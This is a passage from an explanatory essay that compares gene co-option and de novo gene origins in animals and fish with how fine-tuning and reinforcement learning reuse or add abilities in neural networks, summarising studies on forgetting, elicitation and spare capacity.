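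Mixture-of-experts models build this switching into the network. Some of their layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which experts process each token. Developers can create the experts by copying a block from a trained model several times and then training further. This is the closest engineering counterpart to gene duplication, but if identical blocks received the same inputs and contributed equally to the output, their gradients would also be identical, so they would never diverge. The copies diverge because the router treats them differently, for example by sending them different tokens. Copied genes can diverge without a router because mutations occur in each copy separately.

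### Why reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting

The training method also seems to affect how much a model forgets. Several researchers have found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that this is because reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs closer to those of the base model.

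Suppose a base model gives one correct answer 9% of the time and another, equally correct, 1% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it is trained on. Most of the correct ones will be the first answer, so training will usually make that answer more common. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second answer has to raise that answer's probability from 1%. Researchers often measure such changes by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence from the base model is −log 0.09, or about 2.4, for a model that always gives the first answer, and about 4.6 for one that always gives the second.

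Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the circuits inside a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after training it to answer science questions with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To find each circuit, they searched for a limited set of attention heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another question, would change the answer. They then checked how many heads from the original circuit were still in the circuit after training. Among the models that scored highest on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Among low-scoring models, the two methods preserved similar amounts. Models learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning.

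These circuits were very large, so some overlap would occur by chance. The original circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of those in the model. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. A random set of that size would include about 46%. After reinforcement learning, the circuit included 68% of the original heads, compared with about 51% for a random set of the same size. Reinforcement learning still preserved more of the original circuit, but part of its lead reflects the larger size of its circuit.

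The design also makes it hard to tell why reinforcement learning did better. Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied it to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so they were comparing one stage of training with two. They also found a larger KL divergence from the base model after reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. Both results could be right, though, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task.

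Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the model also kept more of its old skills after reinforcement learning, but they found the circuits using chemistry questions. The overlap shows how much of the model's existing circuitry for science questions stayed in use, but it doesn't show whether the circuits for its other skills survived. To test that, researchers would have to find the circuits for the old tasks in the base model and patch the same heads after training. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows, so it may be more likely to build a new goal from existing parts.

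## Whole gene networks put to new use in digits, horns and fly genitalia

When NtrC replaced the missing regulator in *Pseudomonas*, it switched on the genes for a whole flagellum at once. Animals also control large sets of genes through a few regulators, so a change in where those regulators act can switch on many genes in a new part of the body. Biologists have found likely cases in flies, bats and four-legged animals, and in flies they have traced the reuse to individual stretches of DNA.

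### How one gene can switch on many

Nearly all the cells in an animal's body have the same genes but use different ones. Gene regulatory networks control which genes a cell uses, and they have three main kinds of parts. Transcription factors are proteins, such as NtrC, that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. Enhancers are the DNA switches they attach to. Signals pass between cells and change which transcription factors are active. Many transcription factors act on the genes for other transcription factors, so one gene near the top of a network can control dozens below it.

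The larva of a fruit fly breathes through openings at its rear end, the posterior spiracles. The network that builds them works roughly like this:

1. A transcription factor, Abd-B, starts the process in the eighth segment of the abdomen.
2. In the cells that will form the inner chamber, Abd-B switches on two more transcription factors and a signal called Unpaired. In the cells around them, it switches on another transcription factor, Spalt.
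3. These regulators switch on genes that change the shape of the cells and how they stick together.

An enhancer may need several inputs at once. In *Interlocking of co-opted developmental gene networks in Drosophila*, Molina-Gil, Sotillos and colleagues (2023) studied an enhancer that switches on the gene *engrailed* around the spiracle. Forcing Spalt on throughout the embryo's outer layer did not change the enhancer's activity. Forcing Unpaired on everywhere extended the activity, but only to nearby cells that already had Spalt. With both forced on, the enhancer also became active in part of the next segment forward, but no further, so the enhancer must need something else that only the rear of the abdomen supplies. That is probably Abd-B, because the enhancer stopped working in the spiracle when the team altered the two sites where Abd-B attaches.

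A high-level gene therefore has its full effect only where the other inputs are present. For example, the gene *eyeless* can make flies grow extra eyes, but in the wing it does so only near the base, where the cells also make certain signals.

Very different animals can use related gene networks. Sean Carroll, Neil Shubin and Cliff Tabin coined the term "deep homology" in 1997, according to the University of Wisconsin. Ordinary homology is descent from one ancestral structure, as with a human arm and a bat's wing. In deep homology, structures such as the legs of flies and mice share inherited genetic machinery, although no common ancestor had the structure itself. In a 2009 article, the three argued that many new structures arose by modifying such old machinery.

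### A breathing organ's network in the genitals

Male *Drosophila melanogaster* have a small hook on their genitals, called the posterior lobe, that they use to grasp the female during mating. Only a few closely related species have one. *A developmental atlas of male terminalia across twelve species of Drosophila* infers that the lobe arose before the lineages of *D. melanogaster* and *D. yakuba* separated. The spiracles are much older than the lobe.

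Biologists reported in 2015 that the lobe reuses the spiracle network. If so, the network's transcription factors should act through enhancers that already existed for the spiracle, whereas the lobe might well have its own enhancers if evolution had recruited the genes one at a time. According to a summary by Molina-Gil and colleagues, the lobe needs ten genes from the spiracle network, and at least seven of them use the same enhancers in both structures. In the two enhancers that biologists studied most closely, the same binding sites were responsible for activity in both structures.

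Some male swordtail fish have a long extension of the tail fin called a sword, and researchers found 1,784 genes whose activity changed as it grew. About 70% of them were shared with the gonopodium, a modified fin that males use for mating and that evolved earlier. *The Genetic Basis Underpinning Sexually Selected Traits across Different Animal Lineages* (Kang, 2024) presents this overlap as a sign of co-option. The overlap alone is weak evidence, though, because any two growing fins probably have many active genes in common.

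The fly's lobe also depends on a signal and a material that the genitals already had. *A Notch signal required for a morphological novelty in Drosophila* reports preliminary data suggesting that the recruited network caused Delta, an existing genital signal, to spread as the lobe evolved. When the researchers disabled one of the network's key genes, Delta appeared only in its old pattern. *Evolutionary expansion of apical extracellular matrix* proposes that the lobe's cells also became attached to a web of extracellular material that already connected other parts of the genitals.

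### Genes carried along without a function

Shared enhancers can link the gene networks of different organs. Molina-Gil and colleagues found that part of the spiracle network is also active in the testis, in cells that each hold the heads of 64 sperm until their release. Several genes, including *engrailed*, use the same enhancers in both organs.

Arthropods have used *engrailed* in the rear part of each body segment for more than 500 million years. *D. melanogaster* also uses it in the front part of the eighth abdominal segment, where it completes a ring around the spiracle. When researchers deleted the enhancer responsible for this additional use, the males were sterile because their sperm never left the testis. The spiracles developed normally, although the ring had seemed likely to help shape them.

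Molina-Gil and colleagues propose that *engrailed* joined the network because it was useful in the testis, and that its activity around the spiracle was a side effect. They call networks connected in this way "interlocked". Consistent with their account, the hoverfly *Episyrphus balteatus* has neither the ring nor *engrailed* activity in the testis, whereas *Drosophila virilis* has both. But since both appear in the same part of the family tree, this comparison cannot show which came first. Also, a spiracle that looks normal in the laboratory might work slightly less well in the wild.

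If they are right, the ring is a by-product in Gould and Vrba's sense, and evolution could still co-opt it. Several fly species already use *engrailed* in a new place, the front of the wing, where it affects pigmentation.

Interlocking should also slow evolution, much as a second role probably did for some crystallins. However, the link between the spiracle and the testis is only partial. The altered enhancer that no longer responded to Abd-B failed in the spiracle but still worked in the testis, where the cells that hold the sperm do not use Abd-B in adults. The front of the segment could therefore probably lose *engrailed* expression during evolution without males becoming sterile.

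### Digits and the cloaca

Digits seem to have reused a set of enhancers from the rear end of the digestive tract. Mice need the gene *Hoxd13* and its relatives to form digits. The enhancers that switch on the *Hoxd* genes in developing digits lie in a long stretch of neighboring DNA called 5DOM, and deleting it abolishes the genes' activity there.

Zebrafish have no digits, but they have a counterpart of 5DOM, which Hintermann, Bolt and colleagues deleted in *Co-option of an ancestral cloacal regulatory landscape during digit evolution*. The fish version of *Hoxd13* stayed active in the fins, though more weakly in some embryos at later stages. Its activity disappeared completely from the cloacal region, where the gut and the kidney ducts leave the body. Deleting the DNA on the other side of the *Hoxd* genes silenced two other *Hox* genes in the fins, so the method could detect fin enhancers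 where they existed.

In mammals, part of the embryo's cloaca becomes the urogenital sinus. Hintermann and colleagues studied mice in which a piece of chromosome was inverted. When the inversion moved 5DOM away from the *Hoxd* genes, *Hoxd13* was almost silent in the urogenital sinus. A similar inversion that kept 5DOM and the genes together had no such effect. They also identified three enhancers in 5DOM that are active in the urogenital sinus. One of them, CsB, is also active in digits, and another, GT2, is also active in the external genitals.

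Since both fish and mice use 5DOM in the cloacal region, their common ancestor probably did too. Hintermann and colleagues conclude that four-legged animals later co-opted all of 5DOM for digits. In Collège de France's *Do fish have fingers*, Hintermann points out that the cloaca and the digits are both endpoints, the cloaca of the body's tubes and the digits of its limbs.

The main alternative is that 5DOM once had a larger role in fins, which the ancestors of zebrafish lost. The duplication of their whole genome might have disrupted 5DOM. But Hintermann and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the zebrafish 5DOM closely resembles that of gar and bowfin, whose ancestors did not go through this duplication. The resemblance does not rule out a loss before the lineages of these fish separated.

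The strongest known digit enhancer in 5DOM seems to work only in digits, and zebrafish do not have it. Digit development therefore probably relies on a mix of old and new enhancers, not just on reuse of the whole region.

### The membrane of the bat's wing

In most mammals, the tissue between the embryo's digits disappears, leaving the digits separate. Bats keep this tissue in their forelimbs, where it becomes part of the wing membrane. A long-standing explanation was that bats suppress the cell death that normally removes it.

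In *Comparative single-cell analyses reveal evolutionary repurposing of a conserved gene programme*, Schindler, Feregrino and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in individual cells from the limbs of bats and mice. They found similar signs of cell death in both, and stains showed dying cells between all the digits of the bat's wing. But the cell type associated with cell death made up only about 1% of the wing membrane. Most of the membrane came from fibroblasts, which make connective tissue.

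These fibroblasts used genes typical of the part of the limb nearest the body. Schindler and colleagues identified 223 genes that were especially active in fibroblasts from the membrane, the upper limb or both, and 144 of them were especially active in both. Two of the likely regulators, *MEIS2* and *TBX3*, normally help to lay out the limb early in development.

To test these regulators, Schindler and colleagues gave mouse embryos the bat version of one of the two genes, with an enhancer that made it active in the developing paws. Each gene switched on part of the membrane's programme. The paws grew larger, with more cells and more connective tissue, and kept some tissue between the digits. All four embryos given *TBX3* had at least two fused digits. The embryos did not develop wings, but the team had changed only one gene at a time, and mouse cells may lack other inputs that a bat supplies.

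The bat's wing, unlike the fly's lobe, may use different enhancers from the older structure. The MEIS2 protein bound largely different stretches of DNA in the developing bat wing than in early mouse limbs. But those samples differed in species, age and position, so comparing the wing with the upper limb of the same bat embryos would be more informative.

The source of the membrane is not settled either. In *Single-cell expression profiling of bat wing development*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied another species and suggested that the membrane may come from immature cells marked by the gene *PDGFD*. The two teams may have described the same cells in different ways, or the membrane may have more than one source.

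### Beetle horns as modified wing tissue

Beetle horns show why shared genes do not always mean a network has moved. Some male dung beetles have a horn on the first segment of the thorax, while insects have wings only on the second and third. In *Beetle horns evolved from wing serial homologs*, Hu, Linz and Moczek reduced the activity of six wing genes, one at a time, in three species. All six treatments damaged the wings, and five also affected the horn. Often two small bumps remained where the horn should have been, which suggests that the horn forms from a pair of tissues that merge.

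The horn might have evolved by reusing the wing genes, or it might have developed from the front segment's own counterpart of wing tissue. To find out which, Hu and colleagues reduced the activity of *Scr*, a gene that gives the front segment its identity. The beetles grew extra wings on that segment, and the more complete the wings were, the less horn remained.

This could also have happened if *Scr* separately suppressed wings and promoted horns. To test this, the team reduced the activity of *pannier* in another group before reducing that of *Scr*. Reducing *pannier* activity alone removes the horn but leaves the normal wings unharmed. When the activity of both genes was reduced, the extra wings were much smaller and lacked some of their usual surface features. The tissue that normally forms the horn therefore seems to have contributed to the extra wings, as expected if it is a counterpart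 of wing tissue.

So the horn is probably a new use of old tissue together with its genes, rather than a network becoming active somewhere new. Even so, across 41 genes with known roles in wings, activity in the horn differed markedly from that in wings. Hu and colleagues think the horn may share only the core regulators and the earliest steps with wings.

*Rhinoceros beetle horn development reveals deep parallels with dung beetles* identifies 11 genes that shape rhinoceros beetle horns. Most of these genes also shape the horns of dung beetles. The two groups may have recruited the same genes independently, or they may have inherited their horns from the ancestor of all scarab beetles. If they inherited them, most of the roughly 35,000 living scarab species must be actively suppressing horn growth.

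### Recruited programmes and inventions

Reuse cannot explain everything about a new structure. In *Co-option and innovation in neural crest evolution*, Adameyko (2026) tries to distinguish reused parts from new ones in the neural crest, a population of cells that spreads through vertebrate embryos. These cells form much of the face and skull, many nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and the pigment cells of the skin.

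| What neural crest cells form | Adameyko's proposed origin | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cartilage | Recruited from the mesoderm, the embryo's middle layer | Animals without a neural crest, such as octopuses and their relatives, also have cartilage |
| Nerve cells that control internal organs | Recruited from the central nervous system | Similar cells there rely on the same transcription factors |
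| Pigment cells | Inherited from light-sensitive pigment cells | Their gene activity resembles that of the pigmented layer behind the retina |
| Dentin, the hard tissue of teeth | Invented in the neural crest | Only cells from the neural crest make it today |

If Adameyko is right, pigment cells descend directly from cells that already did something similar, so they were neither recruited nor invented. In this respect they resemble the beetle's horn.

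Some of the classifications are disputable. Neural crest cells originate beside the developing nervous system, so they might simply have kept the ability to make the nerve cells that control internal organs. Adameyko replies that such nerve cells normally form on the lower side of the spinal cord, whereas the neural crest forms on the upper side. Bone is harder to classify because it may have begun in the neural crest before the mesoderm co-opted it.

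Evidence that a gene network evolved from scratch is usually weaker than evidence that it was recruited, because it depends on not finding an older source. A new tissue may also be made entirely by genes that had earlier uses, so that only their combination is new.

### Switching on a bundle of behaviours

A small change to a language model could also activate a whole set of behaviours. Suppose pretraining has built a circuit that detects careless writing and continues it with misspellings, wrong dates and faulty code. The base model uses this circuit only after careless text. If fine-tuning on faulty code leaves the circuit permanently active, the model may also produce misspellings and wrong dates, even though the fine-tuning examples contained neither. The change could be as simple as adding constant vectors, as Gröger and colleagues did with frozen models.

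This example is hypothetical, but researchers have found pretrained attention heads that generic tuning seems to activate, and groups of traits that appear together after narrow training.

Unwanted parts may survive more easily in a neural network than in a fly. Natural selection acts on the whole animal, so if *engrailed* seriously damaged the spiracle, the damage would reduce the fly's fitness even if the gene helped its testes. A fine-tuning loss usually measures only the outputs on the training examples, so if those examples contain no dates, the loss doesn't discourage wrong dates.

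Behaviours that appear together are no more conclusive than the swordtail's list of shared genes. To show that fine-tuning has switched on an existing bundle, researchers could run four tests:

1. Find the circuit in the base model, and use activation patching to check that it already produces all the behaviours in some contexts.
2. Check that the fine-tuned model uses the same components with the same connections between them. Biologists did something similar when they found the same binding sites at work in the spiracle and the lobe.
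3. Make only the suspected change to the circuit's input in the base model, as Schindler and colleagues did with *MEIS2* and *TBX3* in mice. All the behaviours should appear. Reversing the change in the fine-tuned model should remove them.
4. Disable the part of the circuit that produces an untrained behaviour, such as wrong dates. If the model still writes faulty code, that part was probably carried along without contributing to the trained task, like *engrailed* in the spiracle.

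If only some of the behaviours appeared in the third test, the result would be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning might have made other changes as well, or the circuit might need inputs that the base model did not supply, just as *eyeless* needs signals that most of the wing lacks.

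## Fish antifreeze genes and newly learned network features

Reuse explains most of the cases so far, but some parts may be real inventions, as Adameyko thinks dentin was. Fish antifreeze proteins allow a direct comparison, because several groups of fish evolved them separately from different material. Salt keeps polar seawater liquid at temperatures that would freeze the blood of most fish. The water also contains ice crystals, and a crystal that gets into a fish can grow until it kills it. Antifreeze proteins bind to the crystals and stop their growth.

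### Three origins for one function

The notothenioids, the dominant fish around Antarctica, have an antifreeze protein made of one short unit repeated many times. The unit is three amino acids, threonine-alanine-alanine, with a sugar attached to the threonine. *Evolution of antifreeze glycoprotein gene from a trypsinogen gene* (1997) traces the protein to the gene for trypsinogen, the inactive form in which the pancreas releases a digestive enzyme. Three pieces of the old gene went into the new one:

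1. The beginning encodes a signal that makes the cell export the protein. Antifreeze needs this signal too, because it works in the blood.
2. The end, which cells do not translate into protein, also stayed.
3. Nine letters of DNA in between happened to spell threonine-alanine-alanine. Repeated copying of these letters produced a new middle section.

The nine letters lay across the boundary between a coding and a non-coding stretch, so they had not encoded this unit in the enzyme.

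Some notothenioids still carry hybrid genes, part antifreeze and part protease, that may preserve an intermediate stage between the two. Bista, Wood and colleagues (2023) found three in the Antarctic toothfish, one of which may still work, in *Genomics of cold adaptations in the Antarctic notothenioid fish radiation*. An icefish from milder waters has only one, and mutations have disabled it. Bista and colleagues date the first antifreeze genes to between 10.7 and 26.3 million years ago, whereas the 1997 estimate was 5 to 14 million. Both ranges overlap with the cooling of the Southern Ocean.

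An Antarctic eelpout has a different antifreeze protein. According to *Evolution of an antifreeze protein by neofunctionalization under escape from adaptive conflict* (2010), its gene came from one for sialic acid synthase, an enzyme that works inside cells:

1. The enzyme could already bind ice weakly.
2. A copying error duplicated its gene.
3. One copy lost the front section of the enzyme and gained an export signal instead. The old gene contained a sequence that needed only a few changes to become this signal, as University of Illinois' *Researchers show how one gene becomes two (with different functions)* explains.
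4. Selection then improved the remaining section, which binds ice.

The evidence for descent from the enzyme is stronger than the evidence for escape from adaptive conflict, which requires the weak ice binding to have been useful while the protein was still inside cells. Christina Cheng, who worked on all three antifreeze genes described here, suggested that the binding protected eggs in cold water, but nobody has shown this.

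Northern cod have nearly the same antifreeze protein as the notothenioids, but their gene came from DNA that encoded no protein. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular mechanism and history of non-sense to sense evolution*, reconstructed how this happened. Cells read coding DNA three letters at a time, and most three-letter groups stand for an amino acid.

1. An ancestor of cod had about 240 letters of non-coding DNA that included, by chance, the makings of an export signal. Next to them were 27 letters rich in GCA, the code for alanine.
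2. Copying errors turned the 27 letters into four neighbouring copies.
3. A change to one letter produced the first antifreeze unit. For example, GCA GCA GCA encodes three alanines, while ACA GCA GCA encodes threonine-alanine-alanine. Further copying errors repeated the unit.
4. The whole stretch probably moved to a part of the genome that happened to contain a promoter, so cells began to read it.
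5. The loss of one letter shifted the groups of three and joined the export signal to the repeats. This may have happened during the move or after it.
6. As the sea froze, selection favoured longer runs of repeats and extra copies of the gene.

The smallest antifreeze protein in cod has only four units, which two doublings would produce, so even an early version could have helped.

Zhuang and colleagues based this history on seven related species. Burbot and cusk, from older branches of the family, have copies of the 27 letters but no antifreeze repeats. Norway pout has similar repeats but no promoter. Whiting has a disabled version of the full gene and lives where it does not need antifreeze. The team also found no relatives of the gene elsewhere in the genomes of two cod species. The fourth step is the least certain, because nobody knows how the DNA moved. Estimates of the gene's age range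 from about 3 million to 18 million years.

| Fish | Source | What the antifreeze gene inherited | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notothenioids | Trypsinogen gene | Export signal and end of the gene | Repeated middle section |
| Eelpout | Sialic acid synthase gene | Section that binds ice weakly | Export signal and stronger binding |
| Northern cod | Non-coding DNA | Nothing from an earlier gene | The whole gene |

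Some cases are intermediate. *Diverse Origins of Near-identical Antifreeze Proteins in Unrelated Fish Lineages* (Rives, Lamba and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some antifreeze genes arose from gene copies that had decayed until they no longer worked.

Even the cod's gene relies on older parts of the cell. The antifreeze effect comes largely from the sugars on the protein, according to *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes*. The cell presumably attaches these sugars the same way it does to many other proteins. Whether an invention counts as new therefore depends on whether we mean the gene or everything the gene needs to be useful. The finished protein is also a poor guide to its origin, since cod and notothenioids evolved almost the same protein from different sources. Similarly, two neural networks that behave alike could have learned to do so in different ways.

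### How often genes arise from non-coding DNA

Biologists long considered it almost impossible for a gene to arise from non-coding DNA. A gene needs an open reading frame, a stretch of DNA that cells could translate without soon meeting a stop signal, and DNA signals that make cells copy it into RNA. Zhuang and colleagues argue that the reading frame came first in cod. Casola, Luria and colleagues (2025) report in *De Novo Genes* that in several other organisms, cells were often already making RNA from the DNA before a longer reading frame appeared.

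In 2012, Anne-Ruxandra Carvunis and colleagues proposed that such genes pass through a stage they called the proto-gene. Cells translate many short stretches of non-coding DNA into small proteins. Most of these proteins do nothing useful and soon disappear, but selection can keep and gradually improve the few that help. Carvunis and colleagues identified about 1,900 candidate proto-genes in brewer's yeast, and estimated that new genes may arise this way more often than by occasional gene duplication.

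Other estimates differ, partly because old genes can look new. Researchers usually start with genes that have no recognizable relatives outside one group of species. But a gene that changes quickly may have relatives too different for a search to find, as happened with the flagellar protein FliO. In 2020, Caroline Weisman, Andrew Murray and Sean Eddy calculated how fast each gene's resemblance to its relatives should fade with evolutionary distance. This fading was enough to explain most of the apparently new genes they studied in fungi and insects.

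In the same year, Nikolaos Vakirlis, Carvunis and Aoife McLysaght reached a lower figure by using the order of genes on chromosomes. If a gene's neighbours are in the same order in two species, they show where its counterpart should be, even if the counterpart's sequence is unrecognizable. They concluded that rapid change explains, on average, at most a third of the apparently new genes in yeast, flies and humans. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Weisman and colleagues asked how many genes rapid change could explain, whereas Vakirlis and colleagues tried to estimate how many it does explain. The remaining genes did not necessarily all come from non-coding DNA.

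The count also depends on what qualifies as a gene. Casola and colleagues describe evidence that yeast cells consistently translate thousands of stretches of DNA that may be new genes. Deleting some of them affects the yeast, but most show no sign that selection has preserved their sequence. Researchers who count every translated stretch will find far more new genes than those who require evidence of a function. Even well-studied cases can be disputed. One team reclassified some supposedly new human brain genes as much older, and another replied that many of them might be new.

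Most emerging genes probably decay before they become useful, as *Propagation of a De Novo Gene under Natural Selection* notes. Even useful ones can be lost. *Orphan and de novo Genes in Fungi and Animals* describes a gene that arose in mice and their relatives and later disappeared from part of the group. House mice without it are fertile but have smaller litters. So genes may often begin in non-coding DNA but last much less often.

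### Unselected abilities in metabolism

Working parts can also have uses that selection never favoured. In their 2013 simulation, Barve and Wagner considered 50 possible carbon sources. When they required random sets of reactions to sustain life on glucose, the sets could also sustain it on about five other sources on average, and on up to 44 others across their samples.

A metabolic network that builds a cell from glucose has to make many intermediate chemicals, and any food that it can convert into one of them may also work. These extra abilities are by-products of reactions the cell already needs. The cod's non-coding DNA, by contrast, had no known use before it became a gene.

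A pretrained language model is more like the metabolic network. It learned its computations because they helped it predict text, but some of them may also work for tasks that rarely or never occurred in that text. If so, post-training might not need to add much.

### Drawing out old abilities or adding new ones

Researchers use the word elicitation for training that draws out an ability a model already has. In 2025, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands of weights could recover 95%. A hundred weights cannot hold much new knowledge, so the model must already have contained most of what it needed for that half of the improvement.

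Fine-tuning is much less effective when pretraining has supplied little to draw on. In another 2025 study, Shiyuan Guo, Henry Sleight and Fabien Roger tried to get language models to reason about mathematics problems in 28 kinds of encoded text. The models reasoned well in codes that were common in pretraining data, such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but poorly in rare ones. Performance improved only slowly with more fine-tuning examples.

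The models could often translate an unfamiliar code into English accurately and still reason badly in it. Being able to read the code and solve the problem separately was therefore not enough for them to combine the two skills. This agrees with Gröger and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning had to supply the entries of an arbitrary lookup table. But Guo and colleagues' result does not mean that fine-tuning can only elicit existing abilities, because the models did learn, though slowly.

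The main dispute is about reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues started it in 2025 by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

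1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model averages 99.4% and the trained model 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that this training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve. But training on the outputs of a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

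One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of attempts and the answer is a small whole number. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only the attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. Another objection is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

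The disagreement may also come from what counts as "new". Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model several made-up ways of transforming a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised together, and to apply more than two in a row. Supervised training on the same data did not produce this ability. Reinforcement learning had given the model a new ability to chain transformations it already knew.

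Later in 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but not completely out of reach. This could explain why other teams reached opposite conclusions with different models and problems. The finding also resembles the flagellum experiment, where selection could act only because the first mutation gave the bacteria some movement.

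These experiments measured what models could do, but not which components they used. A model could solve a new problem with existing circuits, or develop a new circuit for a problem it could already solve. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it is using old circuits or new ones.

### Addition, subtraction and spare units

*Grokking Can Be Steered* did this with networks small enough to analyse in detail. The networks learned to add numbers on a clock with 31 hours. They represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles, using several different rates of rotation. With an ordinary training method, about 84 of the 256 units in the first layer ended up with almost no influence on the output. The researchers could change the method so that the same calculation used nearly all the units.

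They then trained both kinds of network on a new operation and counted the passes through the data that each needed to reach 90% accuracy:

| Starting network | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,410 | 1,200 |
| Trained on addition, many units nearly unused | 640 | 1,800 |
| Trained on addition, work spread over nearly all units | 1,540 | 1,940 |

Subtraction should be easy to build from addition, because it needs the same ingredients with one sign changed:

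cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

But both addition networks had these ingredients, and only the one with spare units learned subtraction faster than an untrained network. When the researchers removed these spare, nearly unused units, subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652. The spare units accounted for about two thirds of that network's advantage over the other addition network. The network apparently used its old features as a guide and its spare units to build new combinations of those features.

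Some tasks needed no new combinations. When the networks only had to add 7 to the usual answer, or give each answer a new label, they learned 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than untrained networks. These tasks are the study's clearest case of reuse, because the hidden features could stay the same and only the last step had to change. Spare units gave no consistent advantage on these tasks.

Every network learned multiplication more slowly after learning addition, taking up to 2,020 passes. Multiplication needs the numbers arranged differently around the circle, so the features learned for addition were wrong for it. No similar obstacle seems to have slowed the evolution of the cod's antifreeze gene, which began in DNA that had no other function.

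It is uncertain how much spare capacity larger models have. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24% of the units in certain layers were nearly unused after one kind of training, but only 0.9% were nearly unused after training with AdamW, which is widely used for language models. If large models have equally few spare units, they may have to change units already in use whenever they learn something new.

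### Adding one feature to a trained network

A theoretical result shows how a network can learn a new feature and keep the old ones. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a task that depends on m + 1 features of the input x:

y = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₘ₊₁·x)

The network learned the first m directions in pretraining. It also has one spare unit, whose very small weights point in a random direction, and fine-tuning has to turn them towards the missing feature.

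Boursier and Flammarion let the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden weights. A hidden unit then turns at a speed proportional to 1/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the initial length of its weight vector. For the same gradient, a spare unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as an old unit of length 1, so it can learn the new feature before the old units have moved noticeably.

The number of examples this takes grows with d, the number of values in each input, but not with the number of old features. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. With 20 old features and 500 input values, a new network would have to learn 10,500 numbers to specify all 21 directions, while the pretrained network would only have to learn the 500 that specify the missing one.

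In an experiment of this size with 4,000 examples, Boursier and Flammarion compared several ways of fine-tuning. Changing all the weights at the same rate distorted the old features and gave worse results on new data. Changing only the output weights preserved the old features but could not learn the missing one. The two-speed method and a penalty for moving the hidden weights both preserved the old features and learned the missing one, but they needed many more passes through the data. The penalty resembles elastic weight consolidation, except that it protects all the hidden weights equally.

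The proof assumes that pretraining has recovered the old features perfectly, that all the features are at right angles to each other, and that the number of input values is large compared with the square of the number of old features. Experiments that relaxed some of these assumptions gave similar results. But a language model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so the proof does not cover it.

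Every fine-tuning method except changing only the output weights reached almost zero training loss, so a low training loss does not show whether a method preserved or damaged the old features. Boursier and Flammarion had to test the hidden features on the pretraining task again to find out. That test does not identify the new feature, and a dictionary of features built only from the base model could also miss it.

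## Reading as a new use of old visual cortex

A child who starts learning to read can already recognize faces, hands and furniture. Learning to read adds a new skill to a visual system that is already trained, much as fine-tuning does to a pretrained network. Evolution cannot have prepared the brain for reading. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) points out that people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago and that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years.

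Skilled readers recognize written words using the visual word form area, a patch of cortex towards the back of the brain on the underside of the left hemisphere. One patient with epilepsy could no longer read words normally after surgeons removed it. According to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, the area is in or near the same place in all good readers, whichever writing system they use. The match between people is only approximate, however. In one group of 19, no single point responded preferentially to written characters in more than about half of them.

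### Recycling and reuse

In 2007, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain this consistency. They argued that a new cultural skill has to find cortex that already does something similar and can still change. The older organization limits what the cortex can learn, and never disappears completely. Three predictions follow:

1. The skill should occupy about the same place in everyone's brain, whatever their culture.
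2. People should learn it more easily if the cortex has to change less.
3. Learning it may slightly weaken older abilities that depend on the same cortex.

In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson made the broader claim that brain circuits routinely acquire new uses, both in evolution and as a person develops, often without losing the old ones. A typical region should therefore contribute to many kinds of task. This kind of reuse resembles that of the duck's lactate dehydrogenase, which works in both the heart and the lens. Recycling is more like the case of NtrC, which became worse at its old role as it took on a new one. To decide between them, researchers need to know what the word area did before a person learned to read, and whether it still does that.

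### What the area did before

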